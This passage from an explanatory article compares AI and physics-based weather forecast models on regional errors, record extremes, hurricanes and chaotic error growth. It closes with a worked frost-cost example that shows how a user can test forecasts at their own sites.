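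The count does not show how much worse AIFS was where it lost. It also uses the IFS analysis as the true weather, which may make IFS look more accurate than it is where there are few stations. Mountains are still an obvious place to check WeatherMesh-6 Global, because its 25 km grid is only slightly finer than AIFS's.

Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, divided the world by politics and wealth as well as geography. They scored six models' 2020 forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa level and the temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. The models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, NeuralGCM, Spherical CNN and an early model by Ryan Keisler. The forecasts ran to ten days on a 1.5-degree grid, with ERA5 as the record of the true weather.

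The study has separate scores for 231 territories, 23 world regions, four income groups, and land and water. A grid cell on a border counts towards the countries on both sides, because otherwise some small countries would have no score. For each model, Masi and Balestriero calculated the largest gap in RMSE between any two groups and the variance across groups. All six models had errors that differed between groups in all four divisions.

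Some inequality in forecast errors between regions is unavoidable, because temperature changes much more from day to day in Siberia than in Singapore. A model with equal errors in both places would be very poor for Singapore. The study includes no physics model, so it cannot show whether AI has widened or narrowed the gaps. For someone choosing between two forecasts, ECMWF's point-by-point comparison is more useful.

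### Record heat, cold and wind

A model can also do well on ordinary days and badly on the worst ones. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on weather more extreme than anything in their training data for the same place and month. Their paper, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, appeared in final form in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

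A land grid cell set a record whenever it went beyond its most extreme ERA5 value for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is far smaller, since one heatwave can set records in thousands of cells. The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and they were compared with the single high-resolution forecast from the physics-based IFS.

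Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat IFS on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather alone, IFS had the lowest error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in the first few days and smaller beyond day five. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, and they nearly always forecast less extreme weather than occurred. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 data and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to live analyses.

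They attribute this to the networks being unable to extrapolate. The training data for these places and months contained nothing beyond the old record, so the forecasts behave as if there were a soft cap near that value. The equations in a physics model work the same way at 45 °C as at 35 °C.

Blur could produce much the same pattern without any cap. If the old record is 38 °C and outcomes of 36, 38 and 40 °C are equally likely, a network trained on squared error forecasts the average, 38 °C. It never predicts a new record, although one occurs a third of the time. A single physics forecast predicts 40 °C about a third of the time, but often on the wrong days.

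Scoring only the records that occurred favors a model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms aren't counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the cases in which a model had predicted a record, and IFS still scored better.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of mistake for 2022 and judged every model against the same ECMWF analysis. The table converts the paper's rates for heat into counts per 100 records that occurred, combining lead times from one to ten days.

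| | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, single forecast | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

IFS missed 62% of wind records, while the AI models missed 90 to 96%. IFS also missed 49% of cold records, compared with 65 to 94% for the AI models.

IFS correctly predicted about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. It therefore scored best when Biegert and colleagues looked only at the records that occurred. When they used a score that includes false alarms, Aurora was generally best and IFS was worst at longer lead times. That score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, although misses are worse for most emergency services. After they corrected for each model's tendency to predict too many or too few records,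 the forecasts were similarly informative, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so.

### Record heat in AI ensembles

Ensembles help separate the two explanations. Their networks were trained on much the same past weather, but not to predict only the average. If the networks could not go beyond old records, the ensembles should fail too.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than that of IFS, and GenCast's was 21% lower.

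Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, while 9 to 17% were hotter than every member of WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction cut the IFS figure to 9 to 16%, so most of those misses came from biases and narrow spread that a weather service can fix. The corrected IFS still had a worse Brier score than either AI ensemble.

The results were weaker at 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again beat IFS, but 50 to 52% of record highs at the stations were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, compared with 62 to 63% for IFS. Local temperatures can be much hotter than a model with 25 km grid cells produces.

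The choice of reference dataset also matters more for extremes than for averages. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the IFS starting states, but only 317,268 were in both. Judged against ERA5, IFS was better than the AI ensembles at predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur.

The good ensemble results suggest that blur explains much of the poor performance in the earlier study, at least for heat. They don't settle the question for record wind or rain. They also suggest that WeatherMesh-6 users concerned about extremes should look at the ensemble members or percentiles instead of the ensemble mean, which WindBorne's headline scores are based on.

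### Hurricanes in 2025

AI's best-known success in forecasting dangerous weather is with tropical cyclones. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center's review of the 2025 season, compares the centre's official forecasts with a Google DeepMind ensemble and several physics models. The table shows the average errors of three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, converted to metric units.

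| | Position of the storm | Peak wind |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, ensemble mean | 123 km | 27 km/h |
| Official forecast | 151 km | 27 km/h |
| ECMWF physics model | 190 km | 55 km/h |
| NOAA hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 198 km | 30 km/h |
| NOAA global model (GFS) | 238 km | 48 km/h |
| Baseline with no skill | 544 km | 57 km/h |

The figures come from about 100 forecasts in one season and leave out the first two storms because the DeepMind forecasts were not yet available. The DeepMind model had lost its lead in position by day five, when its average error was 321 km, compared with 312 km for the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, it was the most accurate for position from two to five days ahead, but the official forecasts were better for peak wind.

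The wind result surprised forecasters because a hurricane's strongest winds blow in a ring too narrow for a 28 km grid to capture. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that the company trained the network on records of nearly 5,000 storms as well as on global weather, so the network learned to predict a storm's peak wind directly.

ECMWF's AIFS had no such training. Local 10, a Miami television station, reported in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that AIFS was excellent on storm tracks in 2025 but had no skill on intensity. ERA5 makes hurricanes too weak, and a network trained on it does the same. In *AIFS-TC* (2026), Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues added a simple correction to AIFS that brought its intensity forecasts close to the best operational ones, from 12 hours to seven days ahead.

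Google's lead on storm position appears in other tests too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN gave better probability forecasts of position than the IFS ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated, though it still had weaknesses in intensity and ensemble spread. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that the DeepMind model was again the most accurate public model for storm tracks in 2026, as of 6 September.

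WindBorne's announcement has no hurricane scores. WindBorne trained WeatherMesh-6 partly on ERA5, so its global model may also underestimate the strength of hurricanes unless the company has corrected for this. A buyer with property on the Gulf coast should ask for scores on hurricanes' peak wind as well as their position.

### The missing butterfly effect

AI models also respond differently to very small changes in the starting state. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows fastest at the smallest scales, in individual clouds and gusts, and then spreads to larger ones. Smaller initial errors grow faster, so each further improvement in the starting state adds less lead time. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

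Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran ensembles of forecasts with smaller and smaller differences between their starting states and measured how quickly the forecast winds diverged. In two physics models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Small differences also grew in the AI models, so their forecasts were still chaotic, but the growth was slow and its rate didn't depend on the initial size of the differences.

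The researchers trace this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at very short time steps reproduced the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on the slow variables alone at longer steps.

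Pangu-Weather, which comes as four networks with different time steps, behaved similarly. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. The one-hour network had something close to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop could come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. The toy atmosphere is therefore clearer evidence for the cause, though it is much simpler than real weather.

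The missing effect seems to do no harm to ordinary forecasts of large weather systems, and may help them. A network can learn how clouds and gusts usually affect a storm without also reproducing their rapidly growing errors. When the starting differences are larger, the forecasts within an AI ensemble spread apart much as those within a physics ensemble do.

It could do more harm in experiments that measure the value of observations. Removing a few balloon readings changes the starting state only slightly, and an AI model may underestimate how much that change affects the later forecast. This could be one reason a physics model reacted more strongly than WeatherMesh-6 to the missing balloons in the February 2026 blizzard experiment.

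### WindBorne's 3-kilometre model

None of these studies tested WeatherMesh. ECMWF tested AIFS, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather and networks they trained themselves, and the studies of regions, records and hurricanes tested other developers' models. A buyer can use their results as a guide to which weaknesses to look for. The only local test of WeatherMesh-6 comes from WindBorne and mainly concerns a separate model with 3 km grid spacing.

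One cell of the 25 km global model covers as much ground as about 70 cells of the 3 km model. In flat country, the larger cells may make little difference to temperature forecasts. In mountains, a town can lie 600 metres below the average height of its 25 km cell. At ERA5's rate of cooling with height, the town would be 2.7 °C warmer than a perfect forecast for the cell.

The 3 km model takes in detailed data on elevation and soil through a separate part of the network. It also uses images from the US geostationary satellites (GOES) and a map that combines data from many US weather radars (MRMS). Radar shows where rain is falling now, and satellite images show clouds building before the rain starts. Both are most useful in the first few hours, because thunderstorms often last less than two hours.

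WindBorne trained this model to predict radar, satellite images, weather station readings, high-resolution regional analyses and ERA5 at the same time. It then checked the forecasts against METAR reports from airports in the contiguous United States. The main baseline was NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics model that also has a 3 km grid.

For temperature and wind speed, the WindBorne model had a lower RMSE than HRRR at every hour after hour 0, the start of the forecast. HRRR was more accurate at hour 0, probably because its analysis already includes readings from many of the stations used to check the forecasts. The WindBorne model forecasts 72 hours ahead, compared with 48 for HRRR, and WindBorne updates it every 15 minutes.

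This is stronger evidence than a score against ERA5 for anyone who needs the temperature in a particular US town. However, WindBorne trained the model on station readings, and the announcement does not say whether it held back the stations used for scoring. Google's results at held-back stations suggest this may not matter much. The comparison also puts HRRR at a disadvantage, because HRRR is a single physics forecast and its sharp detail raises its RMSE. Forecasters value HRRR mainly for thunderstorms, but the announcement does not compare rain or storm forecasts.

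### What a station's temperature score leaves out

A good temperature score is some evidence that a model also forecasts other weather well. Clouds keep the afternoon cool, rain cools the air as it evaporates, and a cold front can lower the temperature by 10 °C in a few hours. A model that gets the temperature right day after day must usually have the large weather systems in about the right place.

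Short-lived events barely affect it. Suppose thunderstorms pass over an airport in 1% of all hours, and a model misses every one of them. Its temperature error is typically 6 °C in those hours and 1.5 °C in the rest, so its overall RMSE is

$$\sqrt{0.99\times1.5^2+0.01\times6^2}\approx 1.61\ \text{°C}$$

A model that caught every storm and had errors of 1.5 °C throughout would score 1.50 °C. The model that misses every storm scores only 7% worse, and it would still beat a model that catches every storm but has a typical error of 1.7 °C.

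Fog is a harder case because it depends on small differences. It usually forms when the air cools to its dewpoint, the temperature at which water begins to condense. If the forecast for dawn is 6 °C with a dewpoint of 5 °C, and the air cools to 5 °C, the temperature forecast is off by one degree. Most people would call that a good forecast, but it may have missed fog on the runway.

Rain amounts are even less closely tied to temperature. Two towns under the same cloud can have the same afternoon temperature while one gets 2 mm of rain and the other gets 40 mm. METAR reports include visibility, cloud height and thunderstorms, so WindBorne or a customer could use the same airports to check fog and storm forecasts directly, but checking rainfall amounts would require gauges or radar.

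### A check on your own sites

A user can combine old forecasts and local measurements in a spreadsheet to run a more relevant test than any published one. The first step is to choose an event that leads to a decision. An orchard owner might choose a temperature below −2 °C at the sensor in the lower field, because that kills the blossom.

In this invented example, running the heaters costs $1,000 a night, and an unprotected frost costs $8,000. Two springs included 200 nights and 20 frosts. The owner compares two forecasts, both available by 18:00 the evening before.

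| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (frost predicted, frost occurred) | 16 | 12 |
| Misses (frost occurred without warning) | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms (frost predicted, none occurred) | 14 | 3 |
| Nights with a correct forecast | 91% | 94.5% |
| Cost of heating | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost of frost damage | $32,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost | $62,000 | $79,000 |

Forecast B is right more often, but Forecast A saves $17,000. B also scores higher, 0.52 to 0.47, on the critical success index, which the National Hurricane Center uses for rapidly strengthening storms. This index is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The index weights misses and false alarms equally, but here a miss costs eight times as much as a false alarm. If a frost did less than $3,750 of damage, B would be cheaper.

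The comparison is fair only if both forecasts are corrected and tested the same way. The owner can use the first spring to correct each forecast's consistent bias, then test both on the second spring. Each site and season needs a separate error count, because a forecast that works in the valley may fail on the ridge.

With an ensemble, the owner can also choose how likely frost must be before heating. Heating costs $1,000 and an unheated frost costs $8,000, so heating saves money on average when the chance of frost is above 1 in 8, which means at least 17 of WeatherMesh-6's 128 members forecast frost. This rule works only if the probabilities are reliable at the site. The owner can check this by taking all the nights with a forecast chance between 10 and 15% and seeing whether frost followed on about one in eight of them.

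Twenty frosts is a small sample. Suppose A caught four frosts that B missed, and B caught none that A missed. If the two were equally good at catching frosts, a split that lopsided, in either direction, would still happen by chance one time in eight. Data from more springs would help most. Adding sensors helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring fields tend to freeze on the same nights.
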